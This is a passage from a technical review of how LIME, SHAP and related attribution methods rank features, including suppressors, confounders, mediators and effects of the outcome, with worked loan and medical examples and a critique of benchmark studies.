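| 700 | 94% | 15.4% | 86% | 12.6% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 17.8% | 96% | 18.1% |

At 400 rows, the procedure was so conservative that it missed most of the causes. In a small dataset, then, failing the test is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

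The guarantee also depends on knowing how the features are distributed, which the analyst usually has to estimate. Wen and colleagues generated knockoffs that matched only the averages and correlations of the features. On a nonlinear problem with 600 rows and 100 features, the false discovery rate stayed between 8% and 13% for normally distributed features. It rose to 29.5%, above the 20% target, when extreme values were more common and features within groups of five had correlations of 0.6.

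Their own method replaces a feature's values with a constant instead of using knockoffs, measures how much the prediction error rises, and sets the threshold with a similar count of negative scores. On the same difficult data, it kept the false discovery rate at about 20%. But it depends on a good model. It found 78% of the causes with a combination of three kinds of model and only 46% with XGBoost alone. In the linear test with 400 rows and 60 causes, it found 8.5% of the causes, hardly more than knockoffs did.

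### Restricted permutations

Shuffling has the same problem that Frye and colleagues saw in marginal SHAP, because it also makes the model score combinations of values that never occur. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example for marginal SHAP, using a regression with interaction terms that predicts Boston house prices in thousands of dollars. For a house worth 8.8, with a predicted price of 6.0, the property tax rate got a SHAP score of 448. Some of the predictions behind that score were as low as about −1,000. A few scores like this can lift a feature far up a global ranking.

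To fix this, they shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. They convert each feature to a normal distribution, predict it from the rest, shuffle the prediction errors and then convert the result back. If the converted features are jointly normal, the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones. In the Boston regression, the importance of a zoning variable fell from about 220 to 0.72. It fell only to 54 with knockoffs built on the same normal scale, so the choice of restriction matters too. The random forest's scores changed much less than the regression's.

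Restricting the shuffle also changes what the score measures. In a test with ten features and a known formula, two causes that both had a coefficient of 1 had a true importance of 0.167 each when uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, their importance fell to 0.033, below the 0.044 of a cause with half their coefficient. The restricted scores matched these values closely for a linear model and a neural network, and less closely for a random forest. A strong cause's lower score correctly measures the information that only that feature carries, but it is also closer to the scores of noise features. Borgonovo and colleagues rank the features but set no threshold, so their experiments don't show how many causes a selection based on these scores would miss.

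### Distractors that pass

A random probe shows how high a feature can score if it is independent of everything else. Calls from a debt collector are not independent of default, so they outscore the probes, however many are used. They also pass the knockoff test, because they still help predict default when income, debt and the other features are known. Suppressors pass the knockoff test for the same reason. More data makes such distractors pass more reliably, since only the probes' scores shrink towards zero.

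Knockoffs would count the collector's calls as a correct discovery. The false discovery rate counts a feature as false only if it adds no information about the outcome, so a list of nothing but distractors could have a rate of zero. The simulations behind the PowerSHAP results use the same standard. Their data generator chooses each example's class first and then draws the informative features based on that class, so all the features counted as correct are effects of the outcome.

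The tests can also reject a real cause. Job loss, the earlier example of a cause that a model can ignore, adds no information once missed payments and income are known, so the knockoff test treats it as noise. Roquero Gimenez and colleagues acknowledge that it is often impossible to find the features that causally affect an outcome from observational data, so they instead look for features that remain associated with the outcome when all the others are known.

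## Can a feature unrelated to the outcome outrank a cause because the model uses it?

Yes, LIME and SHAP can rank a suppressor above a real cause. A suppressor is a feature that is independent of the outcome but helps a model remove noise from another feature. This ranking can occur even when the model is perfect and the scores describe it correctly, so more data doesn't prevent it. Whether the ranking is wrong depends on what the reader wants to know, and researchers disagree about what a score should measure.

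### Overtime pay and savings

Suppose a borrower's ability to repay, $y$, depends only on regular pay $s$ and savings $c$:

$$y=s+0.5c.$$

The bank's form records last month's total pay, $x_1=s+d$, where $s$ is regular pay and $d$ is overtime pay. It also records the overtime pay itself, $x_2=d$, and savings, $x_3=c$, but not regular pay separately. In this example, overtime varies at random and has no effect on the ability to repay. $s$, $c$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

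The model $f=x_1-x_2+0.5x_3$ predicts $y$ without error, because total pay minus overtime is regular pay. Overtime alone has no predictive value. Of the three features, only savings is itself a cause. Total pay includes a cause, regular pay, but extra overtime would raise total pay without improving the borrower's ability to repay.

| Feature | Coefficient | Marginal SHAP | LIME, four bins | Conditional SHAP |
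|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total pay | 1 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Overtime | −1 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.28 |
| Savings | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The marginal SHAP scores come from the earlier formula for linear models, which multiplies the size of the coefficient by the feature's average distance from its mean. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that marginal SHAP gives the same result when features are correlated. LIME's scores are a third higher, and the order is the same. Both methods therefore score overtime, which is independent of the outcome, twice as high as savings, which is a cause.

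If the form records overtime with a random error, the best model relies on it less, but overtime still outranks savings under marginal SHAP until the variance of the error reaches about 87% of the variance of overtime.

Conditional SHAP ranks overtime below savings. When only total pay is known, the best guess is that half of its deviation from the mean is overtime. Overtime's conditional score is half the difference between this guess and the true overtime, or $\frac12(x_1/2-x_2)$. Making overtime a larger part of total pay raises its marginal score without limit, but its conditional score never exceeds 0.40. Conditional SHAP still gives this suppressor a nonzero score, so in the original example overtime would outrank any cause with a coefficient below 0.35.

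### Why the best model needs the suppressor

Psychologists described suppressors as early as 1941. The same problem arises in brain research, where scientists train a classifier on signals from many sensors and read its weights as a map of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two sensors, one recording a brain signal mixed with a heartbeat and the other recording only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first and gives both sensors weights of the same size, although the second records no brain signal.

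In another of their examples, the classifier gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one. The informative sensor alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the other has almost none, and the best combination of the two reaches 0.92. But the factor of two depends on the units. The uninformative sensor's readings vary much less, so it needs a large weight to cancel the noise in the informative one. Marginal SHAP accounts for this variation, and for the same classifier it gives the informative sensor a global score about two and a half times the other's.

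Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the scores for a general version of this two-feature problem. The class $z$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is $z$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and the second is pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma_2$. The two noises have a correlation of $\rho$. The best linear classifier has the weights

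$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\rho\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2},$$

where $\alpha$ only fixes the overall scale. Unless $\rho$ is zero, the classifier uses the second feature. The marginal SHAP scores are $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$, so the suppressor gets a score whenever the model uses it. Its conditional SHAP score is

$$\phi_2=\frac{\alpha}{2}\Bigl(\rho^2h(x_1)-\rho\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}x_2\Bigr),$$

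where $h(x_1)$ is the expected noise in the first feature, given its value. The suppressor's conditional score for one person therefore also depends on the value of the other feature.

For LIME, Wilming and colleagues rely on Garreau and von Luxburg, who showed that when LIME draws its copies from a normal distribution, its coefficients for a linear model are roughly proportional to the model's weights. LIME therefore gives the suppressor a score as well.

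These formulas also imply that, in the two-feature problem, a suppressor's global marginal SHAP score cannot exceed that of the feature it corrects. That feature contains both signal and noise, and the suppressor's average contribution is at most as large as that of the noise. A suppressor can outrank a cause only if there is a third feature with a weaker effect, like savings in the loan example.

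The sign of a suppressor's score can also mislead. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes. For a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 57% if the patient ate 50 units of carbohydrate and 5% if the patient ate 70, because the larger breakfast explains more of the reading. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative conditional Shapley value, as if it protected against diabetes.

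### Weights and patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy for linear models is to replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

$$a_j=\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,f(x)).$$

They call the result an *activation pattern*. It shows which features contain the signal, whereas the weights show how to extract the signal from them. In the loan example, the covariances are 1 for total pay, 0 for overtime and 0.5 for savings. Overtime's covariance is 0 because the model subtracts it completely, so the predictions no longer vary with overtime.

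Wilming and colleagues found a few other methods that give the suppressor a score of zero in the two-feature problem. One is a version of the Shapley value that divides up the share of the outcome's variance the model explains. It gives zero only when the analyst keeps one trained model and reads each feature set's contribution from that model's weights. If the analyst trains a new model for each feature set, the suppressor gets a nonzero score because adding it improves the fit.

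### A benchmark with linear models

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) measures how often suppressors outrank informative features. It uses 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels. The class changes the brightness of two patches, at the upper and lower left. A random disturbance affects the upper left and upper right together. The upper right is therefore a suppressor, because it contains no information about the class but helps a model remove the disturbance from the upper left. Correlated noise covers the whole image.

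They trained logistic regressions, which classified almost perfectly when the signal was strongest. They then ranked pixels by global score and computed the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen class-related pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. They also computed the precision at 90% specificity, which is the share of class-related pixels among those scoring above a threshold that about 90% of unrelated pixels fall below. This second measure puts little weight on class-related pixels that the model may not have used.

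LIME's AUROC levelled off at about 0.6 as the signal grew stronger, so an unrelated pixel outranked a class-related one in roughly four pairs out of ten. SHAP ranked the pixels moderately well, and activation patterns ranked them almost perfectly. Errors increased when the researchers removed the lower-left patch, which left only class-related pixels that also contained the disturbance.

The comparison between LIME and SHAP partly reflects their settings, because SHAP ran in a version that accounts for correlations between features. In the loan example, that version gives suppressors less importance than marginal SHAP does. Activation patterns also do well partly because the benchmark counts a pixel as correct if it varies with the class, which is what the patterns estimate. The class determines the pixels' brightness, so even the correct pixels are effects of the outcome. The benchmark shows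 that LIME often ranks unrelated features above related ones, but it contains no causes that a suppressor could outrank.

### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to nonlinear problems. They generated 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each dataset, with T-shaped and L-shaped figures on a noisy background. There were four tasks:

- In the linear task, the model tells a T in one corner from an L in the opposite corner.
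- In the multiplicative task, the shapes scale the background's brightness instead of adding to it.
- In the moving-shape task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, each either bright or dark. The class depends on whether they match.

The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so pixels just outside a shape can act as suppressors for those inside it.

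Clark and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to a logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. They used two main measures, both with a best value of 1. *Importance mass accuracy* is the share of the total score that falls on the shapes. The other is based on the *earth mover's distance*, which measures how much of the score would have to move, and how far, to put it all on the shapes. For comparison, they also scored the pixels with methods that ignore the model, including two edge-detection filters.

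Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. With smoothed noise, one of the edge filters beat nearly all the methods on the moving-shape and XOR tasks. No method was best overall. Two networks with similar accuracy could produce explanations of very different quality. Similarly, equally accurate models ranked features differently in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

Suppressors may not explain all of the drop on smoothed noise, because fainter shapes could by themselves make explanations worse. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes for each dataset to reach at least 80% accuracy. From independent to smoothed noise, the shapes' weight fell from 0.575 to 0.375 in the moving-shape task and from 0.64 to 0.04 in the multiplicative task. Only the XOR task had the same weight on both backgrounds.

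A later experiment avoids this problem. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, kept the strength of the shapes in the XOR task fixed and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. Every method they tested except their own, PatternLocal, became less accurate.

### How PatternLocal corrects LIME

PatternLocal applies the idea of activation patterns near a single input, where even a complicated model is often roughly linear. It has three steps:

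1. Run LIME or KernelSHAP on the input to get local weights $w$.
2. Take real training examples, weight each by its closeness to the input, and compute $\tilde y=w\cdot x$ for each, which is the local linear model's output.
3. Give feature $j$ the score

$$a_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda},$$

where the covariance and variance use the weights from step 2 and $\lambda$ stabilises the result when few examples lie nearby.

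Overtime is subtracted from total pay because the two are correlated, but LIME's altered copies remove that correlation. The real examples in the second step restore it. If all examples have equal weight and $\lambda$ is zero, PatternLocal gives total pay a score of 0.8, overtime 0 and savings 0.4.

Weighting the examples by closeness weakens the correction. Total pay and overtime are almost uncorrelated among borrowers who have nearly the same amounts of both, so the score of the suppressor, overtime, no longer cancels out. If the weights in the loan example follow a normal curve with a width of 1, the covariances are 0.40 for total pay, −0.20 for overtime and 0.25 for savings. At a width of 0.5, they are 0.17, −0.14 and 0.10, and overtime outranks savings again. Gjølbye and colleagues derive a score of exactly zero for a suppressor in a three-feature example, whatever the weighting, but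 they use the covariances of the unweighted data. Their simulation gave a score close to zero.

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal did much better than all the other methods on the XOR and moving-shape tasks, except that the edge filters matched or beat it for moving shapes on smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues chose the settings by trying 200 combinations for each case and keeping the one whose explanations came closest to the true shapes on separate validation images. A bank could not do this, because it doesn't know the correct explanation. PatternLocal also had four adjustable settings, while LIME had one and several other methods had none, so tuning could help it more.

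Its results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. Gjølbye and colleagues divided each scan into small regions and scored each one. The table gives the average error over all regions and over only those scoring above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one.

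| Method | Distance error, all | Score outside lesions, all | Distance error, highest | Score outside lesions, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

Over all regions, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than the gradient-based methods. Among the highest-scoring regions, it had the smallest distance error of all the methods, but 83% of its total score lay outside the lesions. Integrated Gradients had a smaller share outside the lesions on average, and its results varied widely from scan to scan.

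### Should a suppressor's score be zero?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that an attribution method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, which they call the *statistical association property*. LIME, marginal SHAP and conditional SHAP all lack this property. The argument is based on how people use the scores. A doctor checks whether a model relies on plausible symptoms, a scientist looks for genes connected to a disease, and a bank tells an applicant what to change. According to Haufe and colleagues, all three assume that a highlighted feature is related to the outcome, which is false for a suppressor.

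They also question what it means for a model to use a feature. In the loan example, when a borrower works more overtime, total pay and overtime rise by the same amount, and the prediction doesn't change. Overtime has a large coefficient because the model subtracts it from total pay. Its high SHAP score describes how the prediction would change if someone entered a different overtime figure but left total pay the same, which rarely happens in real life.

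Chen and colleagues accept that a scientist may want scores that are "true to the data", but hold that most users want to explain the model itself and so need scores that are "true to the model". A model that subtracts overtime depends on the overtime column. If a software error filled that column with zeros, the predictions would get much worse, and an engineer looking for the fault would want to see overtime near the top of the list. Wilming and colleagues concede that knowing a feature's influence on the output can help with debugging.

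Chen and colleagues support each position with an experiment. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score and replaced the top features one by one with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was guaranteed, because in a logistic regression the marginal score is exactly the change in the log-odds when a feature moves to its average. The test also measured predicted risk rather than actual defaults.

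The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random as causes, summed their activity and added noise to create an artificial drug response, then trained a Lasso regression to predict it. At every list length, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. Lasso often keeps one gene from a correlated group and drops the others, including real causes, and conditional SHAP gives the dropped genes part of the credit. This result supports using conditional SHAP when the model has missed some causes. The experiment didn't deliberately include suppressors, so it doesn't show how conditional SHAP ranks them.

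Sarpong and Commey likewise assign marginal SHAP to debugging and conditional SHAP to measuring predictive importance. Neither matches the standard of Haufe and colleagues, since conditional SHAP gives overtime a score of 0.28 even though overtime alone does not predict the outcome.

In the loan example, marginal SHAP ranks total pay first, overtime second and savings last. Ranking by correlation with the outcome also puts total pay first (0.63), but savings second (0.45) and overtime last (0).

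| Question | Correct answer | Marginal SHAP | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which column can the bank delete with the least loss of accuracy? | Savings | Right | Wrong, suggests overtime |
| Which features predict the ability to repay on their own? | Total pay and savings | Wrong, ranks overtime above savings | Right |
| Do predictions differ between people with much and little overtime? | No | Wrong, suggests that they do | Right |
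| Which feature can a borrower change to become better able to repay? | Savings | Wrong, ranks it last | Wrong, ranks total pay first |

An analyst who wants a shorter form would do better to follow marginal SHAP. Overtime is unrelated to the outcome, but even if the bank retrains the model afterwards, deleting overtime leaves 40% of the variation in the ability to repay unexplained, compared with 20% for deleting savings.

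The third question matters most when the suppressor is a protected characteristic. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. An auditor may conclude that the model treats men and women differently, even though the correction removes a difference that would otherwise distort the diagnosis. But if the law forbids any use of the patient's sex, the marginal score is the right evidence, because it shows that the model uses that column.

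The association standard also has a weakness, because some features matter only in combination with others. Martin and Haufe acknowledge this and give the example of an outcome that is the product of two independent features. They let the features be 0 or 1, so each one alone does predict the outcome, but the example works if the values are −1 and 1. Each feature is then independent of the outcome, though together they determine it. A method that tests features one at a time would score both causes zero and rank them level with noise.

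The XOR task in XAI-TRIS has the same structure. Each shape is bright or dark equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues still count the pixels in the shapes as correct, because they define importance as either an association with the outcome or a connection to it by construction. The three-feature example for PatternLocal also depends on a combination of features, and each feature alone is independent of the outcome. PatternLocal gives nonzero scores to two of the three, and Gjølbye and colleagues count this as correct. In practice, neither group requires every important feature to be associated with the outcome on its own.

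A feature that has no association with the outcome on its own can therefore score high either because it cancels noise in another feature or because it is a cause that acts in combination with another. The score alone doesn't show which. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that attribution cannot distinguish a watermark that the model merely subtracts from an image from one that it uses as a shortcut to the answer. On a loan form, the correlations between features give a clue. Overtime can cancel noise in total pay only because the two are correlated, whereas two causes that act in combination can be independent of each other.

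## Are causes ranked below noise when features influence one another?

Yes, LIME and SHAP can score a real cause no higher than noise when features influence one another. In the Alberta experiments, this happened to confounders, to a cause that competed with effects of the outcome, and to a cause that acted through mediators. The low score of a cause that acts through mediators correctly describes the model, while much of the apparent error for confounders comes from the causal baseline.

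Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, describe which features an accurate model needs. If every independence in the data reflects the causal graph, the smallest set of features with all the available information about an outcome consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The breakfast carbohydrates in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example belong to this set because they raise blood glucose, as diabetes does. A cause that affects the outcome only through other features is not in the set.

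### Confounders

Suppose larger families borrow more and, at any given level of debt, also default more often. The causal graph has arrows from family size to debt, from family size to default, and from debt to default. Family size and debt are both direct causes of default, so an accurate model uses both.

Suppose family size $c$ has a standard deviation of 1. Debt is $3c+e$, where $e$ is independent of $c$ and also has a standard deviation of 1, and risk is debt plus $c$. One more unit of either feature directly adds one unit of risk, but one more unit of family size also adds three units of debt.

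| Feature | Direct effect per unit | Total effect per unit | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 1 | 2.52 | 1.81 |
| Family size | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.64 |

Marginal SHAP gives debt three times the score of family size because debt varies three times as much. This ranking looks strongly biased towards debt when compared with the direct effects, although SHAP has described the model correctly.

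Ashrafi Asli's second scenario has the same structure. One feature, which he calls the treatment, affects the outcome directly, and several confounders affect both the treatment and the outcome. He grouped the datasets by how strong the treatment was.

| Treatment compared with confounders | Kendall's tau, LIME | Kendall's tau, SHAP | Reciprocal rank, LIME | Reciprocal rank, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
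| Stronger | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Similar | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Weaker | −0.12 | −0.11 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The treatment usually came first, even when it was the weakest cause. In one dataset from the middle group, a confounder also fell below noise:

| Feature | True share | LIME | SHAP | Expected score if the treatment's standard deviation is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.326 | 0.807 | 0.709 | 0.879 |
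| Confounder A | 0.240 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.043 |
| Confounder B | 0.308 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| Confounder C | 0.127 | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Three noise features | 0 | 0.023 to 0.033 | 0.042 to 0.050 | 0 |

LIME ranks Confounder C below one noise feature, and SHAP ranks it below all three.

The "true shares" are raw coefficients, so they are comparable with global scores only if all features have the same spread. The thesis gives every feature a standard deviation of 1, but this can hardly be right for the treatment. Ashrafi Asli generated his data with DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference, which gives each confounder a standard deviation of 1. The treatment is the sum of the confounders, each multiplied by a random coefficient, plus noise. The coefficients can be as large as 0.5 plus half the treatment's effect on the outcome. An older version published by PyWhy, the project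 behind the library, uses nearly the same rule. With three confounders, the treatment's standard deviation is typically about 5.6 if its effect is 10, and about 50 if its effect is 100, the value in the library's examples.

The thesis doesn't report the treatment's spread, but the scores allow an estimate. A standard deviation of 15 gives the last column of the table, which is close to LIME's scores. In a dataset from the third group, with five confounders, a standard deviation of 10 would give the treatment a share of 0.40 and the confounders between 0.05 and 0.20. LIME gave the treatment 0.39 and the confounders between 0.04 and 0.18. SHAP's scores for this dataset differ from LIME's, with 0.28 for the treatment and 0.089 for the only noise feature. A random error in every SHAP score, as large as the noise feature's score, would explain most of the difference. Subtracting the square of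 that error from the square of each score and rescaling the results gives shares within 0.02 of LIME's. Unequal spread is therefore the most likely reason for the treatment's dominance, although only the original data could confirm it.

On this estimate, even a perfect explanation of a perfect network would give Confounder C a score of 0.023 rather than 0.127. The baseline accounts for most of the gap, but it doesn't explain why the confounder ranked below the noise, because 0.023 is still above zero. A further error of a few hundredths, in the network or the explanation, caused that. The network may well have learned the confounders' weights poorly, since the treatment alone, with a standard deviation of 15, would classify at least 97% of cases correctly.

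The thesis also prints the treatment's formula without a noise term. If the data had no noise term either, the treatment would be an exact sum of the confounders. Many sets of weights would then produce identical predictions, and no one could tell from the data which set was the true one.

The negative values of tau in the third group also do not show that causes ranked below noise. In the dataset with five confounders, both methods ordered the confounders correctly and put the noise feature last. Their only mistake, judged against the thesis's baseline, was ranking the treatment first instead of sixth. With two confounders and no noise features, the same mistake gives a tau of (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

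The baseline for this scenario also leaves out each confounder's effect through the treatment. If the three confounders in the table contribute equally to the treatment's standard deviation of 15, one more unit of Confounder C raises the treatment by about 8.6 units. Confounder C's total effect per unit is then about nine times the treatment's, and the treatment is the weakest of the four causes. Both the scores and the baseline would mislead a reader who wants to know where to intervene.

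A distractor that shares causes with the outcome can also rank above those causes. In an example from Ma and Tourani, the outcome is the sum of three independent causes of equal strength, plus noise. A fourth feature, the distractor, is the sum of the same three causes plus separate noise, and has no effect on the outcome. Late electricity bills would be such a feature if family size, income and debt affected them in the same way as default. Ma and Tourani fitted a linear model to every subset of the features and used Shapley values to divide the explained share of the outcome's variance among the features. The distractor got 0.255 and each cause got 0.165.

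The best model with all four features ignores the distractor, because it adds no information beyond what the causes provide. Marginal SHAP therefore gives the distractor a global score of zero and each cause 1.60. Conditional SHAP gives the distractor 1.21 and each cause 1.15, so a feature that doesn't affect the outcome and that the model doesn't use ranks first.

### Effects of the outcome

In this graph, an arrow runs from a cause to the outcome, and others run from the outcome to its effects. The effects often predict the outcome better than the cause does, and an accurate model then relies mainly on them.

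Suppose a borrower's arrears are $y=s+u$, where $s$ is debt and $u$ is bad luck that the form doesn't record, each with a standard deviation of 1. Collection fees are $y$ plus an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best prediction from debt and fees is

$$\hat y=\frac{\sigma^2\cdot\text{debt}+\text{fees}}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The table gives the marginal SHAP scores, along with the typical score of a noise feature in a regression on 8,000 examples.

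| Error in the fees ($\sigma$) | Debt | Fees | Noise feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.066 | 1.06 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 1.12 | 0.001 |

One unit of debt adds one unit of arrears in every row, but debt's score falls to a fiftieth of its initial value as the error in the fees shrinks. Even in the last row, debt scores about nine times as high as a noise feature. Its score falls to the level of noise only when the error is about 0.01, which makes the fees almost a copy of the outcome. With fewer examples, this happens at a larger error.

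Ashrafi Asli's third scenario has a single cause and several effects of the outcome. His printed example also includes three noise features.

| Feature | True share | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 1 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Effect 1 | 0 | 0.505 | 0.524 |
| Effect 2 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Effect 3 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.397 |
| Noise 1 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Noise 2 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Noise 3 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

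He writes that the true cause scored below the random features. This holds only for LIME, which scores the cause below one random feature and level with another. SHAP scores it just above all three random features.

On average, the cause ranked lower than in the printed example, where SHAP ranks it third. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.140 for LIME and 0.160 for SHAP, so its average rank was about seventh or lower for LIME and sixth or lower for SHAP.

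Kendall's tau was also low, at 0.095 for LIME and 0.075 for SHAP, but it is a poor measure here. Every distractor has a true share of zero, so only the six pairs that include the cause have a correct order. Three of the dataset's 21 pairs are between noise features and don't count, and the thesis doesn't explain how it treats the other 12. If those count and half are scored as correct, tau would be only about 0.33 even with the cause ranked first.

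It is less clear why the networks relied on the effects. The formula has one cause and no random term, so the sign of the cause's contribution completely determines the outcome. A network could have classified every case correctly using the cause alone, so the effects, unlike the collection fees, were no more informative than the cause. One possible reason is that the effects varied far more than the cause, since neural networks tend to learn faster from inputs with larger values. This would also explain Effect 2's low score if it varied less than the other two. The thesis gives no formula for the effects, but retraining the networks with all inputs on the same scale would test this explanation.

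### Mediators

When a root cause affects the outcome only through mediators, the graph has arrows from the root cause to the mediators and from the mediators to the outcome, but none from the root cause to the outcome.

In the earlier example, losing a job adds 10 points to the risk of default, six through missed payments and four through lower income. Assume that income and missed payments otherwise vary independently. The weight of job loss in the best model then depends on which other columns the bank includes:

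| Features on the form | Weight of job loss in the best model |
|---|---|
| Job loss, missed payments, income | 0 |
| Job loss, missed payments | 4 |
| Job loss | 10 |

The borrower's situation is the same in all three rows. The first row changes only the job-loss entry, so it describes someone who lost a job but kept the same income and missed no extra payments. That person's risk doesn't change, so a score of zero is correct. But the zero doesn't mean that preventing job losses would leave defaults unchanged.

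Ashrafi Asli's fourth scenario has this structure. In his printed example there are four mediators and four noise features.

| Feature | True share | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | 0.656 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Mediator 1 | 0.147 | 0.598 | 0.638 |
| Mediator 2 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 0.095 |
| Mediator 3 | 0.091 | 0.178 | 0.185 |
| Mediator 4 | 0.085 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| Noise features | 0 | 0.011 to 0.017 | 0.004 to 0.005 |

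LIME ranks the strongest cause below two noise features, while SHAP ranks it just above all four. Ashrafi Asli accepts that a low score makes sense when the model has all the mediators. His baseline for this scenario, unlike the one with confounders, uses total effects, which count the same influence twice, once for the root cause and again for the mediators that transmit it. SHAP divides each prediction only once, so it could not match this baseline even with a perfect model.

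He does count the order of the mediators as an error. Mediator 2 outranks Mediator 4, although its coefficient is only a quarter as large. Unequal spread could explain this too, because a mediator that responds strongly to the root cause varies more and gets a higher score for the same coefficient. To explain SHAP's scores, Mediator 2's standard deviation would have to be about 6.6 times Mediator 4's. DoWhy's random coefficients can produce such a ratio, but the thesis doesn't report the spreads. Over all datasets in this scenario, tau was about −0.02 for both methods and the reciprocal rank was about 0.33.

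Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, attributes such low scores to regression itself rather than to the explanation methods. A regression estimates what each feature adds when the others are known, so a feature that causes the outcome and is highly correlated with it can still appear unimportant. In tests with nine variables, Vowels found the problem in linear models, random forests and neural networks, so a more flexible model does not avoid it. An epidemiologist who uses SHAP to search for risk factors could discard an important one. For that kind of search, Vowels recommends measuring each feature's association with the outcome separately, which would reveal a root cause like job loss but would also pick up the collector's calls.

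A root cause can rank above or below its mediators. Ma and Tourani prove that, for Shapley values of predictive performance, it ranks below a single mediator that contains all the root cause's information about the outcome. With two mediators, the order can reverse. In their example, the outcome is usually "yes" when two yes/no mediators have the same value and "no" when they differ, so either mediator alone is almost useless for predicting it. The root cause has four possible values, one for each likely combination of the mediators, so it predicts the outcome well by itself. Its Shapley value is about 0.22, compared with 0.09 for each mediator, although it adds no accuracy once both mediators are known.

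### Ranking direct causes in larger networks

*A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda, 2025) proposes CENNET, a method that should rank direct causes above indirect ones. For each neuron in a network's last hidden layer, CENNET keeps only the inputs that remain associated with the neuron's output whatever other variables are held fixed. It then scores combinations of these inputs by how much they change the probability of the neuron's output, weighted by the neuron's contribution to the prediction.

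Isozaki and colleagues measured the average rank of the true causes, so a lower number is better. In an artificial test with four causes and six noise features, where each cause contributed separately, CENNET did about as well as LIME and SHAP. It did better in two tests where causes acted in combination. In one of these, a switch feature determined which of six others mattered. CENNET ranked the correct pair nearer the top on average, although it did not put that pair first significantly more often than SHAP. The comparison favors CENNET somewhat, because CENNET scores combinations directly, while Isozaki and colleagues added up single-feature scores for LIME and SHAP.

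They also sampled data from four networks that experts had built, including ones for patient monitoring, severe weather and car insurance. The table shows six of their ten tests. Where an outcome has several direct causes, the figures are ranks among combinations of features, which is why some are so large.

| Outcome | Direct causes | LIME | SHAP | CENNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shunt (medical) | 2 | 6.96 | 37.50 | 28.31 |
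| Patient history (medical) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 3.79 |
| Catecholamine level (medical) | 3 | 103.18 | 96.74 | 24.75 |
| Mountain winds (weather) | 1 | 7.69 | 7.54 | 2.13 |
| Weather scenario (weather) | 1 | 9.06 | 7.72 | 1.43 |
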